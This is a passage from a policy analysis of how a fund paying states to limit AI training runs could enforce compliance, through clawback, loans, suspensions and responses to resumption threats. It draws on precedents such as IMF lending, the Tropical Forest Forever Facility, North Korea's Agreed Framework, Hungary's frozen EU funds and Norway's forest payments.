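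Governments can sometimes reach property that courts cannot, as the freeze on Russia's reserves showed, but a state planning to cheat could move its reserves first. It might also have spent the money by the time inspectors caught it. If the finance ministry had spent $4 billion on hospitals, it could repay the fund only by raising taxes, cutting spending or borrowing, all in response to an accusation that its government would probably deny.

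Clawback is weak, but it helps late in the payment schedule, when tranches fail. At the start of the twelfth quarter, the state has received $11 billion and only $1 billion is left to withhold, so r is about 8%. If the fund could recover even a fifth of the $11 billion, r would rise to 27%. The fund can also use clawback to penalize a violation that inspectors discover after the last payment, when nothing is left to withhold. A fund should therefore include a right of clawback in its agreement, but it shouldn't count on that right when it decides how much inspection it needs.

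#### Substitutes for a lawsuit

The simplest substitute is to subtract the debt from later payments, as the Multilateral Fund's penalty clause allows. The fund can do this without a court, but only while payments remain, so deduction fails at the end of a schedule unless the parties renew the deal.

A bank could also guarantee repayment for a fee. It would repay the fund as soon as the arbitration panel upheld a violation, and then have to recover the money from the state. A fee of 1% a year on $4 billion would be $40 million. But the bank would face the same immunity as the fund, so it would probably demand that the state leave assets with it as security. The state would then in effect be paying a deposit as well as the bank's fee.

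The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, can ask a country to repay money early if the country drew it after wrongly reporting that it had met a loan condition. Repayment is normally due within 30 days. The IMF's board may overlook the error if the country missed the condition by only a little. The IMF has no special power to seize a government's money, but governments have strong reasons to repay because they may need the IMF again and because other lenders take its judgement into account.

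An IMF loan is also easier to recover because the country has to repay it anyway. Early repayment changes only the date, while clawing back a grant requires a government to give up money it considers its own. An AI fund could therefore make each $1 billion payment as a loan and forgive it a year later if inspectors had found no violation. At the start of the twelfth quarter, the state would owe the fund $4 billion for the previous four quarters and would still be due to receive $1 billion. If it refused to repay, it would be defaulting on a debt, which might make its other borrowing more expensive. The state's accounts would also show the $4 billion as a liability, so its finance ministry would be less likely to overlook it.

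### Ecuador's refundable certificates

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave a large oil field under Yasuní National Park untouched if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of what he expected the oil to earn. The United Nations Development Programme administered a trust fund for the contributions. Contributors received interest-free certificates for the amount they had given, and Ecuador promised to redeem them if it ever drilled for the oil.

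The certificates were a form of clawback, and they would have been a weak deterrent even if Ecuador always paid its debts. If donors had contributed the full $3.6 billion, Ecuador could have kept that money by leaving the oil in the ground. But it could have earned about $7.2 billion by drilling, which would have left it $3.6 billion better off than not drilling, even after it repaid the donors. The plan relied on Ecuador valuing the forest, or the world's goodwill, at more than that difference. The certificates paid no interest, so inflation would have made them cheaper to redeem each year. A rise in the oil price would also have made drilling more tempting.

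Correa abandoned the plan in August 2013 and said that the fund had received only $13.3 million, less than 0.4% of what he had asked for. Drilling began in 2016. So little money was involved that Ecuador could honour its certificates or ignore them without much consequence, and an AI fund could learn little from either choice about how a government would treat a claim for several billion dollars.

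The initiative is better evidence about donors. They were asked to pay for restraint that a later president could end, and their only protection was that government's promise of a refund. Some may have doubted the guarantee, and others may not have wanted to spend the money. An AI fund would face both problems, and escrow would help only with doubts about the refund.

### Deductions for lost forest

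Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) on 6 November 2025 to pay countries every year for forest that is still standing. When a country clears forest, the TFFF deducts a multiple of the loss from that country's payment rather than reclaiming money already paid.

According to the World Resources Institute, the plan is to borrow $25 billion from governments and other sponsors for 40 years, use it to attract another $100 billion from private investors, and put the whole sum into bonds that earn more than the facility pays to borrow. The difference should produce $3 billion to $4 billion a year, enough to pay around $4 for each hectare of forest. The sponsors would absorb any losses first. The World Bank acts as trustee. To join, a country must be losing less than 0.5% of its forest a year, and to stay eligible it must not let that rate rise, according to the UN's *TFFF Solutions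 Dialogue Concept Note*.

Mongabay's *Brazil launches fund tying forest cash to steep deforestation penalties* (2025) gives the formula. If a country loses less than 0.3% of its forest in a year, each cleared hectare cancels the payment for 100 hectares, or $400. Between 0.3% and 0.5%, each cleared hectare cancels the payment for 200. A hectare that fire has degraded counts as 35. For a country with 10 million hectares of forest and no fires, the payments would be:

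| Forest cleared in the year | Deduction | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40 million |
| 10,000 hectares (0.1%) | $4 million | $36 million |
| 20,000 hectares (0.2%) | $8 million | $32 million |
| 40,000 hectares (0.4%) | $32 million | $8 million |
| 50,000 hectares (0.5%) | All of it | $0 |

If the higher rate applies to every cleared hectare, the payment drops sharply at 0.3%. A country that cleared 29,000 hectares would lose $11.6 million, and one that cleared 31,000 would lose $24.8 million. A government close to the threshold therefore has equally strong reasons to stop clearing and to dispute the satellite data. Countries may use their own monitoring systems if these meet the facility's standards, so some governments will produce the measurements that determine their own payments.

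The multiple makes up for the low price of forest. A deduction of $4 for each lost hectare would deter nobody, while $400 might at least compete with what some cleared land earns. At that rate, the 671,200 hectares that the Brazilian Amazon lost in 2024 would have cost Brazil about $268 million. But that money comes from the treasury, and a rancher who clears the land loses nothing unless the government enforces its own laws. The World Resources Institute also points out that fire is the only kind of degradation the formula counts, so a country could allow selective logging or new roads in its forests without any deduction.

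Unlike the schedules considered so far, the facility has no planned last payment. A country that clears forest this year loses money this year and still has next year's payment to protect. The deterrent doesn't weaken over time as it does under a three-year schedule, and the facility never has to recover past payments. An AI fund that paid from investment returns could have the same advantages, but it would need to stop payments altogether after a serious violation, because no multiple of a few million dollars would deter a breakout.

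#### A year later

The facility has been slow to raise money. Governments had pledged $6.7 billion by late November 2025. Britain added a £400 million loan in September 2026, which the World Resources Institute welcomed in *UK Invests in Tropical Forest Forever Facility, Boosting Momentum* (2026). In November the Netherlands said it would invest up to $500 million, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hope for World's Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026). That brought the total to nearly $8 billion, about $2 billion short of the 2026 goal, according to EconoTimes' *Tropical Forest Forever Facility Faces $2.1 Billion Commitment Gap for 2026 Goal* (2026). By its first anniversary the facility had a board and an interim charter, but BusinessGreen's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short* (2026) judged its funds insufficient.

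A shortage of capital reduces the penalty for clearing forest as well as the payment for keeping it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil launches Tropical Forests Forever Facility to compensate countries for conservation* notes that the facility pays its investors first and reduces the rate per hectare if too little remains. If $8 billion from governments attracted private money in the planned proportion, the facility would have $40 billion to invest and might earn about $1 billion a year for forests. Spread over the roughly one billion hectares in eligible countries, that is $1 a hectare instead of $4. The deduction for each cleared hectare is a multiple of the payment, so it would fall from $400 to $100.

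An AI fund paying $4 billion a year in this way, as in the $12 billion example, would need about $125 billion in capital, which is the forest facility's full target. Governments would have to contribute about $25 billion before the first payment, more than three times what the forest facility has attracted in a year with Brazil's president campaigning for it.

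## Suspending payments after a violation

When inspectors confirm a violation, the fund's simplest response is to suspend the remaining payments rather than claw back earlier ones. The agreement stays in force, so the state must still keep to the training limit, inspectors stay in its data centres, and payments resume once it complies again. If the fund ended the agreement instead, the state would be free to exceed the limit.

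While payments are suspended, however, the state gets nothing for keeping the limit. In the example, it loses $700 million each quarter it complies without pay, so suspending payments over a small violation gives it a reason to commit a larger one.

### Why a fund might keep paying a violator

Suppose inspectors find an undeclared cluster of chips in the fifth quarter. The donors value the state's restraint at $20 billion and think suspending payments would make the state 20 percentage points more likely to abandon the limit altogether. Suspension would save them $1 billion that quarter but cost them an expected $4 billion, so they would rather keep paying.

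A state that expects the fund to keep paying after a violation has little to fear from the penalty clause. In the extension of Gan's model, a fully conditional payment of 1 lowered the required detection rate from 32% to 22%. If the state thinks there is only a 50% chance that the fund will stop paying, the required rate is 26%. If it is sure that the fund will keep paying, the payment has no deterrent effect and the required rate stays at 32%.

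A fund with several recipients has more reason to suspend payments after a violation, because the other recipients see how it responds. Suppose it pays nine other states on the same terms, and each becomes two percentage points more likely to abandon its limit after seeing a violator paid. Continuing to pay the violator would then cost the donors an expected $3.6 billion, more than the net $3 billion they would lose by suspending payments.

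Berlinschi (2007), in *Reputation Concerns in Aid Conditionality*, models this choice for an aid donor that deals with two governments in turn. The second government sees how the donor treated the first but doesn't know whether the donor is tough, and so prefers to punish, or soft, and so prefers to pay. A soft donor may still withhold money from the first government in order to look tough to the second. It will do so, at least some of the time, if

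cost of withholding < δq

where a government that keeps its promise is worth 1 to the donor, q is the chance that a credible threat would persuade the second government, and δ is the weight the donor puts on the future. With q at 50% and δ at 0.9, a soft donor would never withhold money if doing so cost it more than 0.45.

The result changes if a separate department decides about each government. The first department bears the whole burden of withholding, while the second gets the benefit, so a soft donor always pays. An AI fund should therefore have one board decide about every recipient. But the model gives little reason to expect a fund that pays only one or two important states to withhold payment, since almost no other recipients would be influenced by its example.

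### When suspension should work

Suspending payments can bring a state back into compliance only if the state values the remaining payments more than restarting the restricted training. The state must also be able to undo the violation and know what it has to do to get paid again.

The length of the suspension matters a great deal for the first of these. Suppose the fund stops paying at the start of the fifth quarter and never makes up the missed money. If the state complies for k unpaid quarters, it loses $700 million in each of them and then gains $300 million in each of the 8 − k that remain. Waiting is better than leaving only if

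0.3(8 − k) > 0.7k

which means that k must be less than 2.4. A state facing three unpaid quarters would do better to leave, even if a restart brought it nothing except its lost business. If a restart were worth another $1 billion, it would tolerate only one unpaid quarter. The schedule with a $3 billion final bonus is more forgiving. The state would wait up to four quarters under that schedule, because most of its reward would still be ahead.

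The fund can avoid driving the state away by holding later payments instead of cancelling them. The state would permanently lose only the payment for the quarter in which it broke the rules. Payments for later quarters would go into escrow until inspectors confirmed that the state had repaired the damage, and it would then receive them all. Even a long suspension would only delay those payments, so the state would still have a reason to comply in every quarter.

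Some violations cannot be undone. A state can register an undeclared chip or hand over a missing log, but once it has trained a forbidden model, inspectors have no way to confirm that it has deleted every copy. Suspending later payments might discourage a second training run, but it would not remove the advantage the state gained from the first.

### Payments that continued after broken promises

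The best statistical evidence on whether payers carry out their threats comes from structural adjustment loans. From the 1980s, the World Bank and the IMF lent to governments in instalments on condition that they reformed their economies, for example by cutting budget deficits or lifting price controls.

Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, examined about 200 of these programmes and found no relationship between whether governments reformed and what share of the promised money they received. If lenders had enforced their conditions, governments that reformed would have received a larger share. The World Bank's own 1992 review, which Berlinschi cites, found that governments had met about half of the conditions and received nearly all of the money.

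*What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) covers 182 World Bank loans from 1980 to 1995 with complete data. The Bank's independent evaluators judged that 36% of the programmes had failed, yet the Bank paid out almost all such loans in full. Bank staff spent an average of 101 weeks supervising a failed programme and 69 supervising a successful one, so neglect doesn't seem to have caused the failures. Domestic politics explained the results better. Half of the successful programmes had democratically elected governments, compared with a third of the failures.

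Incentives inside aid agencies help explain why they kept paying. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, points out that agencies usually commit money to a country first and decide later whether to release it. By then, staff have no other use for the money, and a large unspent balance may reduce next year's budget. At Sida, the Swedish aid agency, many country departments spent as much as 40% of their annual budget in the last two months of the year. Only 2% of the staff interviewed said that promotions depended on how well projects had performed.

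Lenders may also keep lending so that a government can repay its older loans. An AI fund that paid in forgivable loans instead of using clawback could create the same problem. It might hesitate to declare a violation if the state would then default on $4 billion.

Svensson's remedy is to commit one sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs, so that the agency has another use for any money it withholds. An AI fund could adapt this by letting complying states share what a violator forfeits, which would also give them a reason to object if the fund kept paying the violator. But they would gain from false accusations too, so none of them should help decide whether a violation occurred. Payments should depend on whether each state kept to the limit, not on whether it did better than the others.

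#### Softer treatment for friends

Later work found more enforcement than Svensson did, but the enforcement was selective. Kilby (2021), in *The political economy of conditionality*, studied World Bank payments to 97 countries with adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. Kilby counted a country as a friend of the United States if it voted with the US more often on UN resolutions the US government considered important than on UN resolutions in general.

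The Bank paid less to countries that were not friends when their economic policy was poor. For these countries, a 20-percentage-point rise in inflation was associated with a fall of about $16 million in annual payments, from a typical $119 million. Inflation made no difference to payments among friends, which accounted for 87% of the observations. This may be why Svensson saw no enforcement in the programmes as a whole.

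Kilby's evidence is indirect. The Bank did not publish payments for each loan, so Kilby used inflation and exchange rates as rough measures of whether governments had met their conditions. But the pattern held in both halves of the period and disappeared when countries had no adjustment loans, as one would expect if the Bank enforced conditions selectively.

The IMF suspended loans more readily. In a survey by IMF researchers, 70% of programmes in the 1990s were interrupted for non-compliance at some point (cited in Stone 2004, *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*). Suspension was usually automatic when a country missed a target. The IMF's board, on which the big donor countries have the most influence, then decided when lending could resume.

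Stone used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to measure how long the IMF's loan suspensions lasted. By the best estimate, they averaged almost 24 months for the countries that received the least US aid and less than six for those that received the most. Membership of the CFA franc zone, a currency area backed by France, shortened suspensions by almost 17 months. A fall in a country's reserves helped predict when the IMF would suspend a loan, but neither reserves nor inflation predicted how long the suspension would last.

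The estimates are imprecise. For US aid, Stone could be confident only that the difference was at least 4.7 months. But favoured countries also seem to have noticed that they had less to fear. Countries with no US aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did at the peak of its US aid. There was much weaker evidence of the same pattern among countries close to France.

Stone also tested one of the excuses for leniency, that cutting off money might bring down a government. Stone found no sign that suspensions made military coups more likely, but they were associated with shorter terms in office for parliamentary governments. Donors that wanted to keep an ally in office therefore had a reason to interfere.

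An AI fund would probably face similar pressure, because the states most worth paying would often be allies or rivals of its donors. Stone's findings suggest that the fund needs a rule for ending suspensions as much as one for starting them. If payments stop automatically when inspectors find a violation, but donors negotiate when they resume, a state with powerful allies can expect a short suspension, while a state without them may conclude that it will never be paid again.

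#### Kenya's reform

The economist Paul Collier wrote in 1997 that Kenya's government had promised the World Bank the same reform, loosening state control of farming, four times in fifteen years. Each time it took the money and later reversed the change. *Rethinking Aid* (Gunning 2001) explains that a threat to refuse future loans doesn't prevent this because the lender's staff have strong incentives to keep lending, and the government knows it. The paper also lists Kenya among the countries where, according to case studies, aid postponed reform.

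Kenya's donors did act together once, in November 1991, when they withheld new aid, partly over corruption and political repression. Within weeks, President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise opposition parties. He was also facing protests at home, so donor pressure does not fully explain his decision. But the donors were united behind a specific demand that Moi could meet quickly without giving up power, and he won the election the following year.

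A state could get paid twice for limiting AI training even more easily than for a farm reform, because it can resume training at any time and then offer to stop again. A rule like the Multilateral Fund's, which bars claiming more money for reductions already covered, would help, provided the fund paying for the limits was willing to turn away a state that had just resumed training.

### Fuel oil for North Korea

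Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, with monitoring by IAEA inspectors. The freeze covered a working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. The target date for the reactors was 2003.

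The payers fell behind almost immediately. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. The consortium building the reactors, led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. North Korea complained repeatedly about the delays, but the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years.

In October 2002 US officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make material for a bomb. They said North Korean officials admitted this, but North Korea later denied having done so. On 14 November the consortium decided to stop oil shipments in December, and said future shipments would depend on North Korea dismantling its enrichment programme.

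North Korea announced on 12 December that it would end the freeze. By the end of the month it had removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it soon restarted the reactor. It also had about 8,000 used fuel rods that the inspectors had been watching, with enough plutonium for perhaps five or six weapons. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

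None of the conditions for a successful suspension held. The oil was worth less than $100 million a year, and North Korea had good reason to doubt that it would ever get the reactors. It could have dismantled the enrichment programme, but nobody had agreed how inspectors would confirm that. The United States would not negotiate until North Korea had given the programme up, so North Korea could take no step that would restore even one shipment.

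The suspension also punished the wrong activity. North Korea was cheating on uranium, but the oil was its reward for freezing plutonium, so cutting off the oil removed a reason to continue the freeze, which was working. The consortium stopped the oil that North Korea was receiving but spent another year building reactors that North Korea had come to doubt it would get.

A slower response, such as cutting part of the oil and offering to restore it in return for inspections, would have risked less. Enrichment was probably years from producing enough material for a weapon, whereas the plutonium was available within months. However, continuing to send oil would have been hard to defend in Washington, and North Korea might have broken the freeze later anyway.

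An AI agreement that limits both training runs and research on algorithms could create the same problem. If the state broke the research rules and the fund stopped all payments, the state would have no financial reason to keep the cap on training. A better agreement would assign each obligation its own share of the money, perhaps $800 million a quarter for the training cap and $200 million for the research rules. The fund could then punish a breach of one while still paying for the other.

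### Hungary's frozen billions

The European Union's dispute with Hungary lasted almost four years and ended better. In December 2022 the EU suspended about €6.3 billion of development money because of concerns about corruption and the rule of law. It was also withholding billions more in pandemic recovery money, as well as other funds until Hungary made its courts more independent.

Hungary changed some of its laws fairly quickly. In May 2023 its parliament gave more power to a council of judges and removed obstacles that discouraged judges from referring cases to the EU's top court. In December the European Commission, the EU's executive, unblocked €10.2 billion, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023).

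The timing made people suspicious because the Commission released the money on the eve of a summit where Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room while the other leaders approved the talks, but he blocked a separate €50 billion package for Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had met the conditions on its courts and that the law required it to release the money. The European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission.

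Both accounts may be partly right. Hungary had passed real reforms, and the EU kept the €6.3 billion frozen. But Orbán also had leverage unrelated to the courts, and he kept using it. Hungary blocked later steps toward Ukraine's EU membership for two years (Liboreiro, Bertuzzi and Zsiros, 2026, *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine's EU accession, ending two-year deadlock*). In 2026 it also held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for two months (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). A state that supplied essential chip-making equipment would have comparable leverage over an AI fund's donors, even if the agreement gave it none.

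Orbán would not make the changes that might have exposed corruption around his government, which is roughly what the first condition for a successful suspension predicts. He valued the €10.2 billion, about 5% of Hungary's annual output, more than control over a judges' council, but apparently did not value the remaining money enough to allow an independent investigation of his allies.

#### After the 2026 election

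Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026 and made unlocking the frozen money a priority. In May he reached a political agreement with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. By 31 August, Hungary had adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation and, according to its transport and investment minister, met every condition for about €10 billion of recovery money (Xinhua, *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds*, 2026). That day was also the programme's final deadline, which probably added pressure to act.

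The EU agreed to release the development money 34 days after Hungary gave notice of its reforms. The Commission received the written notice on 9 September, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). Two weeks later it proposed releasing the money, and the EU's governments agreed on 13 October. The reforms included giving Hungary's anti-corruption authority more power and tightening rules on conflicts of interest, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (2026) reported that Hungary also moved to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office.

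Hungary got back only €4.2 billion of the €6.3 billion. Most of the difference probably expired under EU budget rules, which cancel funds a country has not used within a set period. Hungary lost about €1 billion that way at the end of 2024. This gradual loss is useful because it makes delay expensive for the recipient without cancelling all the funds at once.

It is hard to say how much the suspension contributed, because Magyar wanted to fight corruption anyway and voters had many reasons to remove Orbán. But the money gave the new government a reason to move quickly, and the conditions specified what it had to do. The delay is discouraging for an AI fund, because more than three years passed before a government willing to meet the remaining conditions took office, which is longer than the fund's whole payment schedule.

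The EU could also safely wait because suspending payments gave Hungary no reason to do more of what the EU objected to. A state that has broken a training limit has such a reason, since restarting training would bring in the business it had given up.

### Norway's forest payments

Norway agreed to pay Guyana, Brazil and Indonesia to reduce the loss of their forests. Payments to Guyana ended as planned, payments to Brazil stopped because of a change in policy, and Indonesia cancelled its deal because Norway hadn't paid.

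Norway agreed in 2009 to pay Guyana up to $250 million over about five years if it kept its forest loss low. Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt estimated in 2019 that the programme reduced tree cover loss by 35% between 2010 and 2015 and avoided 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. They compared Guyana with a weighted combination of other countries chosen to match its earlier record. Tree cover loss increased after the payments ended.

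This is among the best evidence that payments can produce restraint, and also that the restraint may last only as long as the payments. The evidence is limited because gold mining causes much of Guyana's forest loss, and miners respond to the price of gold as well as to government policy. The end of a payment schedule also differs from a suspension, since Guyana could not restart the payments by clearing less forest. Even so, the case shows what a state might do if its payments were suspended and it stopped believing they would resume.

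Brazil set up the Amazon Fund in 2008 to receive money for reducing deforestation, and Norway was by far its largest donor. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government abolished the committees that ran the fund, and Norway and Germany suspended their payments. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021.

The suspension didn't change Bolsonaro's policy, and it probably didn't cause the increase either. He had campaigned on opening up the Amazon, and the Norwegian payment due that year was only about $33 million. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restored the fund on his first day as president in January 2023, and Norway resumed its support. Deforestation fell to about 9,000 square kilometres that year. As in Hungary, suspension didn't change the policy of the government that had broken the terms, but it kept money available for its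 successor.

Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion in 2010. After years of work on institutions and measurement, the two governments agreed on a first result, a reduction of about 11 million tonnes of emissions in 2016 and 2017, for which Norway would pay $56 million. Norway still had not paid in September 2021, when Indonesia cancelled the agreement and blamed the delay. The two countries signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway paid the $56 million soon afterwards.

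A dispute over how to transfer the money ended the deal between Norway and Indonesia, even though Norway had not accused Indonesia of breaking its promises. Forest loss in Indonesia remained well below its earlier peaks during the year without an agreement, which suggests that the government had its own reasons to protect forests. An AI fund could not count on states having their own reasons to limit training, and a state that lost patience with a late payment could restart its training runs within days.

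### Matching the response to the breach

In these cases, suspension worked best when the payer asked for something specific that the government could do without losing power, and when the money at stake was large enough to matter. It worked badly when the payer was unreliable, or when the government thought the forbidden activity was essential to its survival or political programme. An AI fund can control how reliable it is and how clear its demands are, but it cannot make a government value money above power. It therefore needs to reserve suspension for breaches where losing the money is still likely to change the government's behaviour.

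The following scale would suit the $12 billion example:

| Confirmed breach | What happens to the money | How payments restart |
|---|---|---|
| Records missing after the deadline | The state loses that quarter's $1 billion; later payments continue if it shows compliance | The state supplies complete records for the next quarter |
| Undeclared chips, with no sign of a forbidden run | The state loses that quarter's payment; later ones go into escrow | The state registers the chips and explains their past use; inspectors confirm this within 60 days |
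| A forbidden run that inspectors catch before it finishes | The state loses that quarter's payment and the next; later ones go into escrow | The state switches off the cluster, surrenders the partly trained model and accepts extra inspections for two quarters |
| A completed forbidden run | All remaining payments stop | None under this agreement |

Under the middle two rows, the state could still earn most of the remaining money. If inspectors caught it with undeclared chips in the fifth quarter, it would lose $1 billion but could still collect $7 billion. After bearing the cost of the limit, it would be $1.4 billion better off over the remaining eight quarters than if it left. If inspectors caught a run in progress, the state would lose $2 billion, and coming back would be worth only $400 million. The fund could add a final bonus to make returning more attractive, though a state willing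 to start a forbidden run may not return for any reasonable sum.

Repeated small breaches should also bring heavier penalties. A state that lost its records three times in two years might be careless, or it might have decided that a quarter without scrutiny is worth losing $1 billion. By the third time, the fund should treat missing records like undeclared chips, and inspectors should look for a training run that the records might have revealed.

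While a training run is in progress, a fast response matters more than a large penalty. The fund's next quarterly payment might be two months away, and the run could be over by then. Inspectors should alert the other members and demand a shutdown without waiting for the review. A missed payment is unlikely to stop a government that has decided to finish the run, so if the state refuses to shut it down, other governments will have to rely on chip controls, sanctions or their own AI programmes.

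The inspection body should start and end suspensions under the agreed rules, so that donors cannot favour their friends. There is a case for letting donors override a suspension if they believe that stopping the money would provoke a dangerous restart of training. A large majority of them, perhaps three-quarters, could vote to keep paying for three more months, and would have to publish the vote count and their reasons. Frightened donors would probably find a less open way to pay if the rules did not allow this, and a public vote would at least let other recipients see that the fund had made an exception.

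The rules should bind the fund too. If a payment is more than 30 days late without a finding against the state, the fund should owe interest, and the escrow holder should pay the state from a reserve. A government still waiting for its money would then have an option other than restarting training. Indonesia had no such option, and neither did North Korea when its oil deliveries were late.

The hardest case, in the last row of the table, is a state that has completed a forbidden run. It has no payments left to lose, but it still has its chips and could train a second, larger model. The donors might then want to offer it a new agreement. If they did, the state would have both a powerful model and another chance to be paid, and every other recipient would learn that breaking the limit could lead to a better offer.

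## Can a recipient threaten to resume training for more money?

A state can get a better offer without breaking the limit. It can pass every inspection for a year and then announce that it will restart its large training runs unless the fund doubles its payments. This resumption threat differs from secret cheating because the state hides nothing. Better inspections make cheating harder to hide, but they may help a state that makes a resumption threat. Inspectors who confirm that its chips are idle but in working order give the fund reason to believe that it could start next week.

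### When it is fair to ask for more

It is harder to tell a threat from a reasonable request. Suppose AI services become more valuable after the first year, and the state in the example is now giving up $1.4 billion of business a quarter instead of $700 million. At the agreed price of $1 billion a quarter, it loses $400 million each quarter it complies. If its government says it can't go on like this, it is probably telling the truth.

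One way to tell a warning from a threat is to ask what the state would do if it knew that the fund would never pay more. With costs of $1.4 billion, it would leave a $1 billion deal anyway, so saying that it will leave is a warning. If it demands $3 billion and says that it will restart training for anything less, that is a threat, because it would be better off accepting $2 billion than restarting, and only the hope of more money explains the demand. Strictly, any demand above $1.4 billion fails this test. A fairer limit is $1.7 billion, because the state signed on the understanding that it would come out $300 million ahead each quarter.

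Whether a demand is a threat depends on the state's conduct as well as the sum. A government with a fair claim can show its figures to an arbitration panel and keep to the limit while the panel decides. If it instead demands $1.7 billion by Friday and starts reconnecting its chips, it is making a threat, even though the sum is reasonable. If the fund refuses even to look at the figures, it is taking advantage of a state that has kept its word.

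### What the threat needs in order to work

The argument that conditional payments invite extortion has five premises:

1. The state can restart large training runs quickly.
2. Restarting would leave it better off than the current deal, or the fund believes that it would.
3. The fund values the state's restraint at more than the current price.
4. The fund cannot bind itself to refuse new terms.
5. The fund and its donors have no cheaper response than paying.

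A state that has only switched its chips off could restart within days. Restarting would take much longer if the chips had left the country or if inspectors had removed the fast connections between them. Other governments would need to respond in time, and Gan's shrinking response window suggests that this gets harder as a pause goes on.

Restarting training would often leave the state worse off. At the start of the fifth quarter it still has eight payments to come, each worth $300 million after costs, so on the original terms it would lose $2.4 billion by leaving. Its threat to restart is then a bluff, unless restarting would bring it something beyond the business it gave up, such as military power. But the fund cannot look up what military power is worth to another government.

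Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay analyse a take-it-or-leave-it offer made under this kind of uncertainty in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*. More states accept a higher offer, but it wastes money on those that would have accepted less. Suppose that a quarter of restraint is worth $2.4 billion to the donors, and that they think a restart is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $2 billion a quarter to the state. Their best offer is $1.2 billion, which the state rejects 40% of the time. If the restraint were worth $4 billion or more to them, their best offer would be the full $2 billion. Every state would accept that, including one that would earn only $700 million from a restart, so a fund that fears a catastrophe has good reason to pay even a state that is bluffing.

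A change of government can make a bluff more believable. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models talks between a foreign power and a country that may elect a hawk or a dove. In the model, hawks are better placed to renegotiate after an election because they can credibly threaten to walk away when a dove could not. A fund that signed with a friendly government might face a much more convincing threat from the next one, even if the country's chips were the same.

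The fund almost always values restraint at more than the price it pays, since otherwise it would not have signed. A state can extract at most the difference between the two, so donors would be unwise to publish their estimates of that difference.

Whether the fund can refuse new terms depends partly on how many states it pays. If it pays ten and gives one of them an extra $500 million a quarter, the other nine will probably ask for the same, and the extra payments could total $20 billion a year. A fund with one recipient doesn't have this reason to refuse, which is the weakness Berlinschi found when modelling threats to suspend payments.

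For some recipients, donors have cheaper options than paying more. If a middle-sized state imports its chips, the donors could refuse to sell it more, which would probably cost them less than an extra $4 billion over the remaining eight quarters. This would not affect chips already in the country. Donors have few cheap ways to respond to the United States or China.

### The buyer who waits

In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2011), the economist Bård Harstad studies the opposite problem, in which a payer puts off paying because the other side is behaving well. In his example, the owner of a forest could profit by cutting it down, but a potential buyer would lose even more if it disappeared, so a sale would benefit both. However, the buyer enjoys the forest for as long as it stands, whether or not anyone has paid for it.

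If the owner expects the buyer to pay soon, she will leave the trees alone, which gives the buyer no reason to pay. But if the buyer were never going to pay, she would cut, and he would then wish he had paid. Each side therefore acts unpredictably. In any period the buyer pays with probability b, and if he doesn't, the owner cuts with probability c. Each probability is just high enough to leave the other side indifferent between acting and waiting.

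Let C be the owner's profit from cutting, E the buyer's loss, P the price and δ the value today of a dollar next period. In the simplest case of the version by Harstad (2013), where the buyer pays nothing to protect the forest after the sale,

b = C/(P − C) × (1 − δ)/δ

c = (1 − δ)P / (E − δP)

These formulas apply to the example if the three-year deal is treated as a single purchase. A state has stopped its large training runs without a contract and hopes that a fund will offer it $12 billion. Restarting would be worth $8.4 billion to the state, the business it would otherwise lose over three years. A restart would cost the donors $20 billion, and a dollar next quarter is worth 98 cents today. The fund then has a 4.8% chance of signing in any quarter, and if it doesn't sign, the state has a 2.9% chance of restarting. The state eventually restarts 37% of the time, although signing on the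 first day would have left the state $3.6 billion and the donors $8 billion better off than a restart.

Harstad mentions a real case of this kind, in which villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

The waiting also gives the owner a bad incentive. If cutting becomes more profitable, she is more tempted to cut, so the buyer has to pay sooner to stop her. With the price fixed at $12 billion, the effect in the example is large:

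| Value of a restart to the state | Chance that the fund signs in a given quarter | Chance that it ever signs | What the state's position is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6bn | 2.0% | 42% | $6.1bn |
| $8.4bn | 4.8% | 63% | $8.6bn |
| $10bn | 10.2% | 80% | $10.2bn |

A state hoping for an offer should therefore build more data centres, because each dollar this adds to the value of restarting is worth slightly more than a dollar to the state. It gains nothing by making its restraint more valuable to the donors, because any rise in the price is offset by a lower chance of a sale. In the 2011 version of the model, where the owner names the price, the forest is certain to disappear if both sides are patient, so the power to set the price can leave the owner without a sale.

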